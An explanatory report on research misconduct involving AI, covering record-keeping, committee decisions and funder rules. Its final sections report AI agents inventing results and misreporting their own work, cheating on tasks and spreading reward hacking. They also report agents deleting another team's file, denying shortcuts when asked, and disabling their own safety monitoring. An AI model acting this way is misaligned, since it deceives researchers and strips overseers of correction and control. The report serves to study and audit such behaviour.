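| Document version history | Whether text grew gradually or arrived in large blocks | Where a pasted block came from |

ORI's guidance on AI does not specify which materials to retain, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura. Ankura proposes that institutions decide in advance when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded files, model information and intermediate files once an allegation arises. It warns that by then the evidence may be spread across personal devices, outside platforms and temporary chats. Arizona tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs from the start.

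US federal agencies have more freedom to delete AI-related records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* classes some of them as "transitory", which means an agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. That may suit office work, but Arizona's rule is better for research because a prompt that seemed disposable when a researcher typed it can become the main evidence two years later.

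Neither Arizona nor Ankura reports testing its advice. Without such tests, or results from the NeurIPS request for version histories, it is unclear how often these records settle a dispute.

### How a chain of hashes exposes later changes

A log that its owner can edit is not enough to prove how work was done. A common remedy uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

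A hash chain links the entries of a log in order:

1. The software writes entry 1, "Run 1: accuracy 61%", and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. It writes entry 2, "Run 2: accuracy 58%", joins h₁ to it, and hashes the two together to get h₂.
3. It joins h₂ to entry 3 and hashes them to get h₃, and continues in the same way.

In general, hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text.

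Suppose the researcher later changes run 1 to 71%. Entry 1 no longer matches h₁. If he replaces h₁, h₂ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But he could recalculate the whole chain in moments, so a chain that only he holds proves very little.

The chain becomes useful when someone else has one of its hashes. If the laboratory's software sends the latest hash to the university every evening, and Tuesday's was h₅₀₀, then changing any of the first 500 entries will produce an h₅₀₀ that doesn't match the university's copy. The hash by itself does not reveal the entries, so the laboratory can keep the log private until there is a dispute.

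Many researchers already use such a chain. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, includes the hash of the previous version in each new one. But Git lets users set dates by hand and rewrite a project's entire history, so an investigator needs a copy from a server that the author did not control.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. A researcher can hash an invented measurement as easily as a real one, and the deposited hash proves only that the entry existed by Tuesday evening. The chain also cannot show that nothing happened outside the log. A researcher could keep several chains and later produce the most convenient one, which the university can prevent by accepting only one chain per project. A researcher could also run an experiment 40 times on another computer and log only the best result, and the university can't prevent that unless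 it also has records of the other computer.

### What record-keeping costs

Text takes little storage space. A researcher who exchanged 50,000 words a day with a chatbot would produce less than 100 megabytes a year. But one saved copy of a trained model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a project may save dozens of copies.

Privacy is a more serious problem. People discuss their health, their colleagues and their unfinished ideas with chatbots, and a full log may also contain patient data or a manuscript the researcher was reviewing in confidence. ORI advises universities to consult lawyers before securing clinical records, and chat logs with such material need the same care. It makes sense for researchers to keep the logs themselves, separate from private chats, and deposit only the hashes. An investigator would then ask for the entries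 relevant to a specific allegation.

The burden also falls unevenly. A large laboratory can have its software record everything automatically, while a researcher without institutional support may have only a free chatbot account and one laptop. Someone who used no AI has no chat log to show and can't prove that none exists. So a missing log should count against a researcher only if a rule required her to keep one and she had the means to.

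AI has also made false records easier to produce. A researcher can ask a model for three months of notebook entries, including failed runs and spelling mistakes, or for a series of drafts leading up to a finished paper. A history that an author produces only after an accusation is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. Daily deposits of hashes make such forgery harder, but they will not stop someone who planned the fraud from the first day. They force the forger to start before anyone is suspicious and prevent later changes to earlier entries.

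### Did the agent run the experiment?

Suppose an AI agent reports that it trained a small language model three times with a new method, and that average accuracy on a 1,000-question test rose from 62% to 71%. Each training run needs eight processors for four hours. The agent has also written a detailed log of its work.

That log is part of the agent's account, so it can't confirm that account. The overseer should start with records that the agent had no permission to change. The software that passes the agent's commands to the computer can keep its own list of them, which should contain three launches of the training program. The bill from the company that rents out the processors should show 96 processor-hours for three four-hour runs on eight processors. If it shows 32, there was time for only one run.

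These records show that a program ran, but it may not have been the one in the report. The overseer compares the hashes of the code that ran and the code in the report. She then re-marks the saved answers from each run. If the three runs got 705, 712 and 713 questions right out of 1,000, the average is 71%, as reported. She can also load the saved models and check that they give those answers. Models that reproduce the answers are much harder to fake than a file of scores.

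If all of these records agree, the agent almost certainly ran the experiment, but it may still have left something out. If the command list shows eleven runs and the report includes only three, that would suggest the agent picked the best results, though some of the other eight may have crashed. A method description frozen before the first run would show how many runs the agent had planned.

Repeating the experiment does not show whether the agent ran it in the first place. If a new run also reaches about 71%, the result is probably reproducible, but the agent could have guessed the figure or taken it from a similar paper. If the processor company has no record of any job and the agent had no other computer to use, the agent did not run the experiment, even if the figure is right.

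## How cases are decided and what follows

Records can show that a chatbot produced the numbers in a paper, but a committee must still decide whether the person who published them committed misconduct. It has to judge what that person knew, how far their conduct departed from normal practice and how strong the evidence is. Committees have decided few AI cases so far. Most of these concern references to works that do not exist, and committees in neighbouring countries have reached different conclusions on similar facts.

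### What a US committee has to find

Under the US rule, a misconduct finding requires fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that departs significantly from accepted practice and was committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The allegation must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. According to Ankura, ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI left these requirements unchanged and created no separate category of AI misconduct.

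A conventional case can easily meet the conditions. According to its *Case Summary* on Daniel Andrade, a former University of Oklahoma researcher, the Office of Research Integrity found by a preponderance of the evidence that he had intentionally and knowingly falsified or fabricated data in two grant applications, and that this departed significantly from accepted practice.

AI cases are harder to decide mainly because of the researcher's state of mind. A researcher who asks a chatbot for fake measurements and publishes them acts intentionally. One who notices that her assistant's table came from a chatbot and submits it anyway acts knowingly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Many AI cases will depend on whether the researcher was reckless, because the obvious defence is that the researcher didn't know the model had made something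 up.

Whether that defence works should depend on what she did about the risk. Suppose a chatbot copies 500 blood pressure readings from scanned forms and invents 30 where the handwriting is illegible. If she compares 100 readings with the forms, she will probably find about six invented ones. If she compares only ten, she has a better than even chance of finding none. A committee might call that careless, which is not enough for a federal finding. If she knows that models invent things and checks nothing, the committee could reasonably call her reckless.

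Denmark, Norway and Sweden instead require intent or gross negligence. Gross negligence depends mostly on how far someone fell short of the care expected of a researcher, so never having thought about the risk is a weaker defence there.

A US misconduct finding requires only a preponderance of the evidence, so a committee that considers an allegation 55% likely to be true can make one. Norway requires a clear preponderance for the facts behind a misconduct finding, so the same committee would probably have to exonerate the researcher there.

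Even the low standard can be hard to apply when a finding has several parts. Suppose a committee thinks it 70% likely that someone invented the data, and 70% likely that, if so, the accused knew. Each part meets the standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether to apply the standard to each part or to the whole. A committee should explicitly ask whether the accused knew, since proof that the data are false does not answer that question.

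A score from software is not enough either. A detector's flag may be more likely to be wrong than right where violations are rare. Denmark's national misconduct board holds that a plagiarism complaint should identify each copied passage and its source, which a report from a text-matching program does not do. The board restated this rule in a case about a PhD thesis, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2026). The case also shows that a low score can mislead. The student's supervisor had advised submitting the thesis because the program reported very little overlap. The student's lawyer said that less than 1% of the thesis was copied, but the board examined 40 passages and unanimously found misconduct.

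### Four uses of AI under the US rule

**Invented data.** A researcher who has a chatbot make up patient readings and reports them as measured meets every condition for misconduct, because no field accepts this and her prompt shows that she did it on purpose. The same numbers would be acceptable if she had labelled them as synthetic and used them to test a program.

**Non-existent references.** Invented references are less clearly fabrication, because the US definition covers made-up "data or results". In a list published in May 2026, NIH and ORI staff wrote only that presenting such references as real "could constitute data fabrication". The label fits a review article better than the introduction to an experimental paper. The number of invented references is also evidence of the author's state of mind. One among 60 suggests that she missed an error, while 20 suggest that she looked up none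 of them.

Using AI to brighten a whole photograph evenly doesn't change the result. Using it to remove a faint band from a Western blot changes the data, just as doing so with an older image editor would. Tools that sharpen images or remove noise are harder to judge, because they can add detail that the microscope never recorded and the researcher may not realise it. A committee would need the original file to see what changed. Altering an image can be misconduct even if the image never appeared in a journal. ORI sanctioned a former postdoc at Mount Sinai over images in an unpublished manuscript and two progress reports to a funder, according to Retraction Watch's *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says*.

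**Undeclared language editing.** A researcher uses a chatbot to improve her English, leaves the data alone and ignores the journal's request to declare the chatbot's use. She has not fabricated or falsified results or plagiarized anyone's words, so the case fails the first condition. She may have hidden the editing deliberately and departed from what her field expects, but those conditions matter only if the first is met. The journal can still reject or correct the paper, and her university can act under its own rules.

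### Is undeclared AI writing falsification?

Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* that undeclared use of AI to write papers is a form of misconduct. He starts from the part of the definition of misconduct that covers manipulating research processes so that the record does not accurately represent the research. He argues that an author who has a model write a paper has manipulated a machine to get a quick product that may be wrong, and that by not declaring it, the author also misrepresents where the knowledge came from. Tang thinks this holds even if the author intended no errors, because a lack of effort and openness has already misrepresented the work.

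Tang would apply this to light uses too. An author who declares only language polishing should supply the prompts and the original draft. If it turns out that AI wrote the first draft, the declaration was a misrepresentation of research. Tang concedes that the idea may sound "extreme or even far-fetched", and that editors usually treat undeclared AI use as a breach of journal policy.

The argument stretches the definition of falsification too far. Falsification concerns a record of data or results, and an honest measurement stays accurate no matter who wrote the text reporting it. A false statement about who drafted the introduction misrepresents authorship, and the US rule excludes authorship disputes from misconduct.

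Tang's argument is stronger when writing or reading is itself the research. If a review article states that two authors screened 3,000 abstracts, but a model screened them all, the article misdescribes its method. That is falsification on an ordinary reading of the term, even if the model screened them well. Tang also has a point about authors who check nothing. If a model's unchecked draft contains false results, the author may have been reckless. But the misconduct would then lie in the false results, and disclosing the AI use would not excuse it.

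### What funders have said

NIH goes further than the federal definition by refusing to consider grant applications that AI has substantially developed. It announced the policy in July 2025 and has applied it since that September, even to applications in which AI developed only one section. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case to ORI and also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant (NIH, 2025).

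The financial penalties may matter more than the referral to ORI, because a chatbot-written research plan may contain nothing that counts as misconduct. NIH can act on the grant without waiting for ORI. This makes the policy easier to enforce but riskier for applicants, because the notice does not define "substantially developed" or specify how NIH will detect it. The policy also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, which can reduce the number of AI-written proposals without anyone having to prove who wrote them.

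NIH and ORI were more cautious in their May 2026 list, qualifying nearly every item with "could" or "may". Their examples include papers or applications generated entirely by AI, including AI agents, that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. Staff also wrote that they do not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices.

Under the National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct, which mentions AI tools, a researcher who fabricates data with a chatbot can't argue that the chatbot did it. But not every chatbot error is misconduct by the user under this definition.

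European funders' positions are mostly advice about conduct. The Swedish Research Council encourages researchers who use AI to follow the principles of reliability, honesty, respect and responsibility, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. Those principles are sensible, but it would be hard to decide a case with them. In Denmark, by contrast, the misconduct statute covers applications for research money, so an applicant can commit misconduct before any research begins.

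### Two Danish cases with different outcomes

The first two Danish decisions on AI, both from 2025, concerned invented references. *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the annual report of the board Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, gives the reasoning for each.

In the first case, a grant application with 20 partners contained eight references made up by AI, all in an introduction written by a consulting firm. The board decided that using fictitious references without disclosing it was fabrication. But the researchers named in the complaint had neither written the introduction nor been responsible for contributing to it, and they had reviewed the application as their own guidelines required. The board found neither intent nor gross negligence, and therefore no misconduct.

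In the second case, an author submitted a manuscript whose introduction contained ten AI-generated passages with fictitious references. One of the invented works was attributed to a "John Doe", according to University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. The journal's editor noticed the errors, and the author withdrew the manuscript. Danish media later identified him as Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen.

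The board found misconduct. It interpreted "data" broadly, to include references, and judged that Bonde had been at least grossly negligent. He had acknowledged a mistake and blamed personal pressure and stress, but the board normally gives these no weight. Danish law does not treat fabrication as misconduct if it was of only minor importance to the research. The board held that an introduction influences a study's design, so these passages were not wholly peripheral.

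Bonde disputes the decision, but the board refused to reopen the case in November 2025. In 2026 he tried again with a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at his former university. According to University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026), the opinion treats data as the material under study, such as measurements or historical sources, and not background literature. Bonde's lawyer adds that the board should have weighed his condition at the time, which a doctor and a psychologist had documented. The manuscript was also an English adaptation of an article he had already published in Danish, and the invented passages changed neither its analysis nor its conclusions. The request was still pending when University Post reported on it in September 2026.

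Another Copenhagen law professor, Thomas Riis, finds it hard to see why fictitious sources should not count as data, because the law's preparatory documents call for a broad reading. His view seems right for Denmark, but it would not settle the question under the US rule.

Bonde's lawyers have a better point about consistency. In December 2025 the board found no misconduct in a thesis with 38 plagiarised passages, largely because most of them were in a background chapter. It is hard to explain why a background chapter matters so much less than an introduction. The two cases do differ in another way, since a copied passage may be accurate, while an invented one has no basis.

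### Norway, Sweden and Hong Kong

A Norwegian case shows that much can depend on whether anyone repairs the references. In February 2025, a university library received a warning about an article by a PhD candidate and their supervisor. Staff eventually found six references to nonexistent works across two articles. The authors blamed repeated revisions, translation and a language-editing firm. The firm replied that it was cautious about changing references and that it delivered all its edits as tracked changes.

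The university's integrity committee didn't believe the authors. It concluded that AI was clearly the more probable cause, found both guilty of misconduct and recommended retracting the first article. It considered the use of real researchers' names in the invented references an aggravating factor.

The candidate, who denied using AI, appealed to the national committee, Granskingsutvalget. Its *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026) overturned the finding in March 2026. The committee did not think anyone had clearly established how the errors arose. More importantly, it asked whether the articles' claims had support in real literature. The authors had named the works they meant to cite in four cases and removed two references, changing only one word of the text. The committee therefore regarded the references as closer to sloppiness than to invention. It still found a breach of citation norms, called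 the candidate negligent and rejected inexperience as an excuse.

Whether a real paper supports a claim is a good test of an article's soundness, but a less reliable test of how the article was written. A well-read author can often find a real paper to support a claim that a chatbot wrote, especially if the claim is commonplace. A correction that cites such a paper shows that the claim was defensible, but it doesn't show that the author had read anything before making it.

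Sweden's national board was stricter about a doctoral thesis at Lund University with 14 fabricated references. The author denied using AI and said the citations in the text were correct and only the reference list was wrong. Under the Norwegian reasoning, that might have counted as evidence of sloppiness. The Swedish board found misconduct, but Lundagård reports that the author kept the doctorate because the thesis had already passed.

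In Hong Kong, the university handled the case itself. In October 2025 a journal published a paper on fertility in which at least 20 of 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reported that the University of Hong Kong confirmed in December that AI had generated false references in the paper, which a PhD student had written. The student had not declared using AI and faced disciplinary proceedings, according to The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*. The corresponding author, Paul Yip, resigned as associate dean and from research-related roles, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

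| Case | Invented references | Did AI produce them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish grant application | 8 | Yes | Fabrication, but no misconduct by the researchers |
| Danish manuscript (Bonde) | 10, with passages of text | Yes | Misconduct; he has asked the board to reopen the case |
| Norwegian articles | 6 | Not established; the author denied it | Misconduct finding overturned on appeal |
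| Lund thesis | 14 | The author denied it | Misconduct; the author kept the degree |
| Hong Kong paper | At least 20 | Yes | University discipline; retraction requested |

The decision on the Danish application depended on who had written the passage, and the Norwegian decision on what the references supported, so this table doesn't establish a threshold of about ten references. The cases suggest that proof of AI use is often unnecessary. Someone who cites a work that doesn't exist is responsible for the citation whether it came from a chatbot, a reference manager or a bad memory.

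A Dutch case about a student's thesis shows the risk of assuming fraud. An examination board found fraud partly because three sources cited in the text were missing from the bibliography, and it concluded that they were invented. The judge searched for them himself and quickly found a matching source for each, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*. He accepted that ChatGPT had garbled a bibliography of real works and ruled that such an error is not necessarily fraud.

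### Cases that fall outside the misconduct rules

Retraction Watch reported in September 2026 that the Swedish board had dismissed the case over alleged AI-invented references in Virginia Dignum's book. The dismissal does not necessarily mean the board ruled that nothing was wrong. Its 2024 figures, as reported by Uppsala University, count 15 dismissed cases separately from the 16 in which it cleared the researchers and the five in which it found serious but unintentional deviations.

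The same board rejected a complaint about a professor's partly AI-generated expert opinion for a Swedish education faculty because the opinion was not research. The professor had sent a revised version, then resigned from the assignment and given up the fee. The faculty's dean said there was no clear procedure for such incidents, according to Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026). An expert opinion can affect someone's career as much as an article can, so a university needs its own rule for such opinions.

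Dartmouth's review of its provost is the most detailed published decision on undeclared AI writing, though it was not a misconduct case. Besides the chemistry paper, the committee found that Schnell had broken *The Washington Post*'s policy by not disclosing AI use in an opinion piece, which was about cheating with AI, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). The committee concluded that he had fallen short of the college's ethics code, its honour principle and its medical school's professionalism policy. It also checked his explanation that the chemistry publisher had only recently begun to require disclosure, and found that the requirement dated from at least 2023.

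Schnell resigned although nobody had accused him of inventing a result. For a senior figure, the damage to reputation from hidden AI use can be worse than any penalty under misconduct rules.

ORI does not appear to have published a misconduct finding based on the use of generative AI. Its cases take years and are confidential until they end, so some involving AI may be under way.

### Investigating one's own colleagues

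A university that investigates its own researcher has a conflict of interest. If it finds misconduct, it can lose grant money, a prominent employee and some of its reputation. But it may want to look tough when newspapers are covering the case.

The published cases contain both kinds of error. In Finland, two professors alleged fabrication and plagiarism in 19 publications with 30 authors. The national board on research integrity, TENK (2025), found violations of good practice in a broad sense, but the university's report and its rector's decision were so deficient that the board sent the case back. In Norway, the national committee thought the university had been too harsh. At Dartmouth, a committee of four of the college's professors and a trustee found against the second most senior person in the administration.

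An outside appeal therefore seems more useful than a general suspicion of universities, but the US system provides less of one than it used to. Previously, a researcher who contested an ORI finding could present evidence afresh at a hearing before an administrative law judge. In its 2024 revision of the rule, HHS replaced the hearing with a review of the written record. This saves time, but it makes the university's original investigation more important because the judge will rely on the file the university compiled.

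Deadlines are weak under the same revision. HHS had proposed a 60-day limit for an inquiry but extended the limit to 90 days after universities objected. A university that takes longer has to write down its reasons.

The Norwegian case concerned six references and took 13 months. The university's integrity committee found misconduct by the PhD candidate less than two months after the library received the warning. The candidate appealed in June 2025, but the university did not forward the appeal until December. By the time the national committee removed the finding, the candidate had lived with it for most of a year.

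ORI also now publishes very few findings of misconduct. It received 446 allegations in 2025, opened 147 cases and carried over 231 from earlier years, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026). It closed 127 cases, not counting administrative closures. It published only two misconduct findings that year, according to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s first finding of 2026* (2026).

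The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* also lists low counts from earlier years: seven findings in 2016 and three in 2021. ORI blamed the pandemic and staffing for the 2021 figure. Its director in 2016 pointed out that cases can properly end without a finding. Still, two public findings a year give universities little guidance on how to decide new kinds of cases, including those involving AI.

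Denmark's board is small too, but it publishes its reasons. In 2025 it found misconduct in two cases and passed five to the researchers' institutions as possible questionable research practice. In one of those five, a complainant alleged that a researcher had used one or two animals per group while reporting more. The files did not contain data from the nine animals claimed, but the board found no misconduct. It could not rule out that someone had mistakenly counted repeated analyses of one animal as separate animals, and it could not tell whether measurements that nobody could reproduce came from deception or from not understanding the procedure.

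### Journals

Journals treat similar failings very differently. Journals corrected the Norwegian articles. The Hong Kong journal at first defended its paper, and the request for a retraction came from the author. Schnell's chemistry paper was published without a disclosure of AI use. But according to Retraction Watch, researchers said a journal halted an astrophysics paper, for which AI had done the research, after three rounds of review because it lacked a disclosure.

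Some of this variation is reasonable, because a missing declaration in a sound paper calls for a milder response than a false result. But authors can't predict how a journal will respond, and if it merely rejects a suspicious manuscript, the author can submit it elsewhere. Tang notes that journals might not tell the author's institution when they see the problem as a breach of policy.

Retraction does not stop people from using a result either. Retraction Watch's database holds more than 64,000 retractions, but a reader with a saved copy or a second-hand summary may never see the notice. Russian news outlets, for example, hailed a cancer breakthrough and missed the paper's retraction. AI tools can make this worse. A study listed by Retraction Watch found that freely available ones do not reliably detect, exclude or flag retracted papers. A researcher who asks such a tool for a literature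 summary could cite a retracted result without opening the paper.

### Penalties, and what deters

US penalties range widely. For three years, Andrade may take part in federally funded research only under supervision. Ariel Fernandez, a former Rice University scientist, received one of the longest exclusions. According to PolicyRisk, the government barred him from federal grants and contracts for 15 years from March 2026, after ORI found that he had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly fabricated or falsified data. A separate 15-year ban on advising the Public Health Service began nine months earlier.

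Repayment is another option. In 2026 a court ordered a historian to return grant money over a "pattern of plagiarism" in books, Retraction Watch reported. Requiring universities to repay grant money gives them a reason to supervise their researchers, but also a reason to avoid finding misconduct.

People who report misconduct risk being sued for defamation. A Swiss court cleared a sleuth in a defamation case in 2026 and awarded him legal costs. A court also dismissed the defamation claims against the Data Colada bloggers, after more than a year. Even sleuths who win spend months defending themselves, which may deter others from speaking up. Universities can better afford a long dispute, such as Gino's suit against Harvard.

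There is no good evidence on which of these penalties deter research misconduct. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the true rate of fabrication before and after a penalty changes. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If that applies here, a 15-year exclusion may deter fewer people than a modest penalty that most offenders expect to receive.

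The chance of a federal finding is small. If 100,000 researchers work on PHS-funded projects and 0.2% of them falsify data in a three-year period, which is the lowest survey figure, that is about 67 people a year. Two ORI findings would put the risk at about 3%. Universities punish others without publicity, so the total risk is higher, but unpublicized penalties can't deter other people.

Some measures are useful even if they deter nobody. Supervision and exclusion from funding make it harder for the same person to repeat the misconduct, and a retraction protects readers who see it. Other measures may discourage scientists from correcting their own errors. A national funding agency in India now requires applicants to disclose their retractions, which helps reviewers spot a pattern. But unless applicants must also give the reason for each retraction, a scientist who finds a serious error in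 her own paper has a reason not to retract it.

Frequent, mild consequences probably have the best chance of reducing undeclared AI use. A journal could ask a random sample of authors for their earlier drafts and publish a correction whenever a disclosure proves false. Authors would then have reason to expect that someone might check, but those who made false disclosures would keep their jobs and, if the science is sound, their papers.

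## Research carried out by AI agents

Misconduct committees ask what a person knew, but when an AI agent runs a whole study, perhaps nobody knew that a number was false. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found many agent-written papers whose results or methods did not match the agents' own files. The rate varied greatly between agents, and an automated auditor given only the paper detected these mismatches little better than chance.

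### From question to paper

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a better way to classify X-ray images. The agent searches the literature, proposes a method and plans the experiments, choosing which datasets to use and which older methods to compare it against. It writes the code, trains a model and checks the scores, then usually changes something and tries again. It then drafts a paper from its notes and output files, and a second model may review the draft.

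False results can enter at any of these steps. The agent may plan to use only easy datasets. Its code may include X-rays reserved for the final test in the training data, an error called leakage, so that the model is tested on images it has already seen. The agent may run 30 versions and report only the best. If a run crashes, it may fill the gap in the table with a plausible number, or describe the method it planned instead of the one it coded. Human researchers also do all of these things, but more slowly.

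Reviewers have accepted papers produced this way. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produced the first entirely AI-written workshop paper to pass peer review, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Sakana had arranged the test with the workshop's organisers and withdrew the paper before publication. In 2025, ACL's main conference accepted a paper from Zochi, a system whose output people check at three points, as Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) note in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

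Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author and also used AI reviewers. Authors had to state how much of the ideas, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI, and they had no reason to hide its use. Readers learn more from these statements than from the usual conference checklist, but the statements don't make the results more reliable.

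### Choices that the paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle the researchers had invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

To look for leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% three times and 97.5% once. It had generated its own data or used only part of the data supplied, rather than using the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

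Another test examined which experiment a system chooses to report. Good practice is to choose using the training and validation scores and to look at the test score only once, at the end, because picking by test score favors lucky results. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, the best will score nearly 73% by chance.

Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards.

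The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately reported only favorable measures. Some choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory picked datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four 82% of the time, however the list was ordered.

The researchers then tested whether an auditor could catch four such faults: poorly chosen datasets, leakage, misused measures and selective reporting. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and had a language model judge each project. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones.

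Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. This result is a good argument for that requirement, but a weaker one for letting software decide which projects are faulty. If one project in ten had a fault, the auditor would flag 78 faulty and 270 sound projects in every 1,000, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The researchers also planted some of the faults themselves, and natural ones may be harder to spot.

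### Papers that do not match their files

Zhang and colleagues gave three general-purpose coding agents 13 topics in computer science and had each agent write three papers per topic. The 117 papers cost about $9 each. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with the agent's code and output.

| Share of papers with this fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
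|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods do not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| References are invented or have false details | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned work is missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Kimi Code invented results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. It also spent the least time, about four hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code. Codex seldom misreported anything but often wrote small pilot studies that could not have shown much. An agent can report its experiments accurately and still produce poor research. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have been accepted at a leading conference.

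An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers more favorably, giving them an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers could also open the files, the average fell by 0.85 points. The manuscript-only reviewer also judged human work poorly. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers of the same papers.

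In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited projects carried out by a different system, AutoSOTA, which searches for AI models with better scores. They excluded 92 of the 188 projects, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. Of the remaining 96, 28 had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. The most common mismatch was a method that differed in substance from its description (10 projects), followed by leakage (seven). One project had results typed directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset.

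So outright invention was much rarer than in Kimi Code's papers. AutoSOTA may be more reliable, or the projects with missing files may have been worse than the rest.

Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but the work was still misdescribed in eight of them. A rerun can also miss another kind of mismatch, as when one report credited better estimates of treatment effects to one technique but the code used a different one.

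Shen and colleagues also compared automated auditors. One, which they adapted from Luo and colleagues, found all 28 faulty projects, but its accuracy of 31% implies that it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. Their own tool, ReAgent, did better. Its figures imply that it flagged 39 projects, 23 of them correctly, and missed five faulty ones. The comparison is slightly unfair because the adapted auditor was designed to find other faults. A person still has to check what either tool flags, which takes far longer than generating another paper.

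### How current models differ

The models in these audits are no longer the newest. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a more recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

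OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These tasks are not research, so the 0.8% figure does not measure the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's papers with invented results. The differences between agents are still large enough to matter when choosing one. A low rate per task can also add up over a project. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 50 steps would cheat at least once in about a third of its projects.

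More capable models won't necessarily cheat less. CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the institute's researchers suspect the cause is how models are trained.

Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

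Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Agreement among agents doing the same study is therefore little reason to trust the result if they have read each other's work. An overseer who finds a cheat should remove it from the shared record and keep a copy where the agents can't read it.

### What an agent reports about its own work

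An agent's own answer about whether it took a shortcut is weak evidence by itself, although asking is the easiest way to check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated in the institute's cybersecurity tests and that most would not admit it when asked.

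In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's limits and used deception. The catalogue collects bad cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

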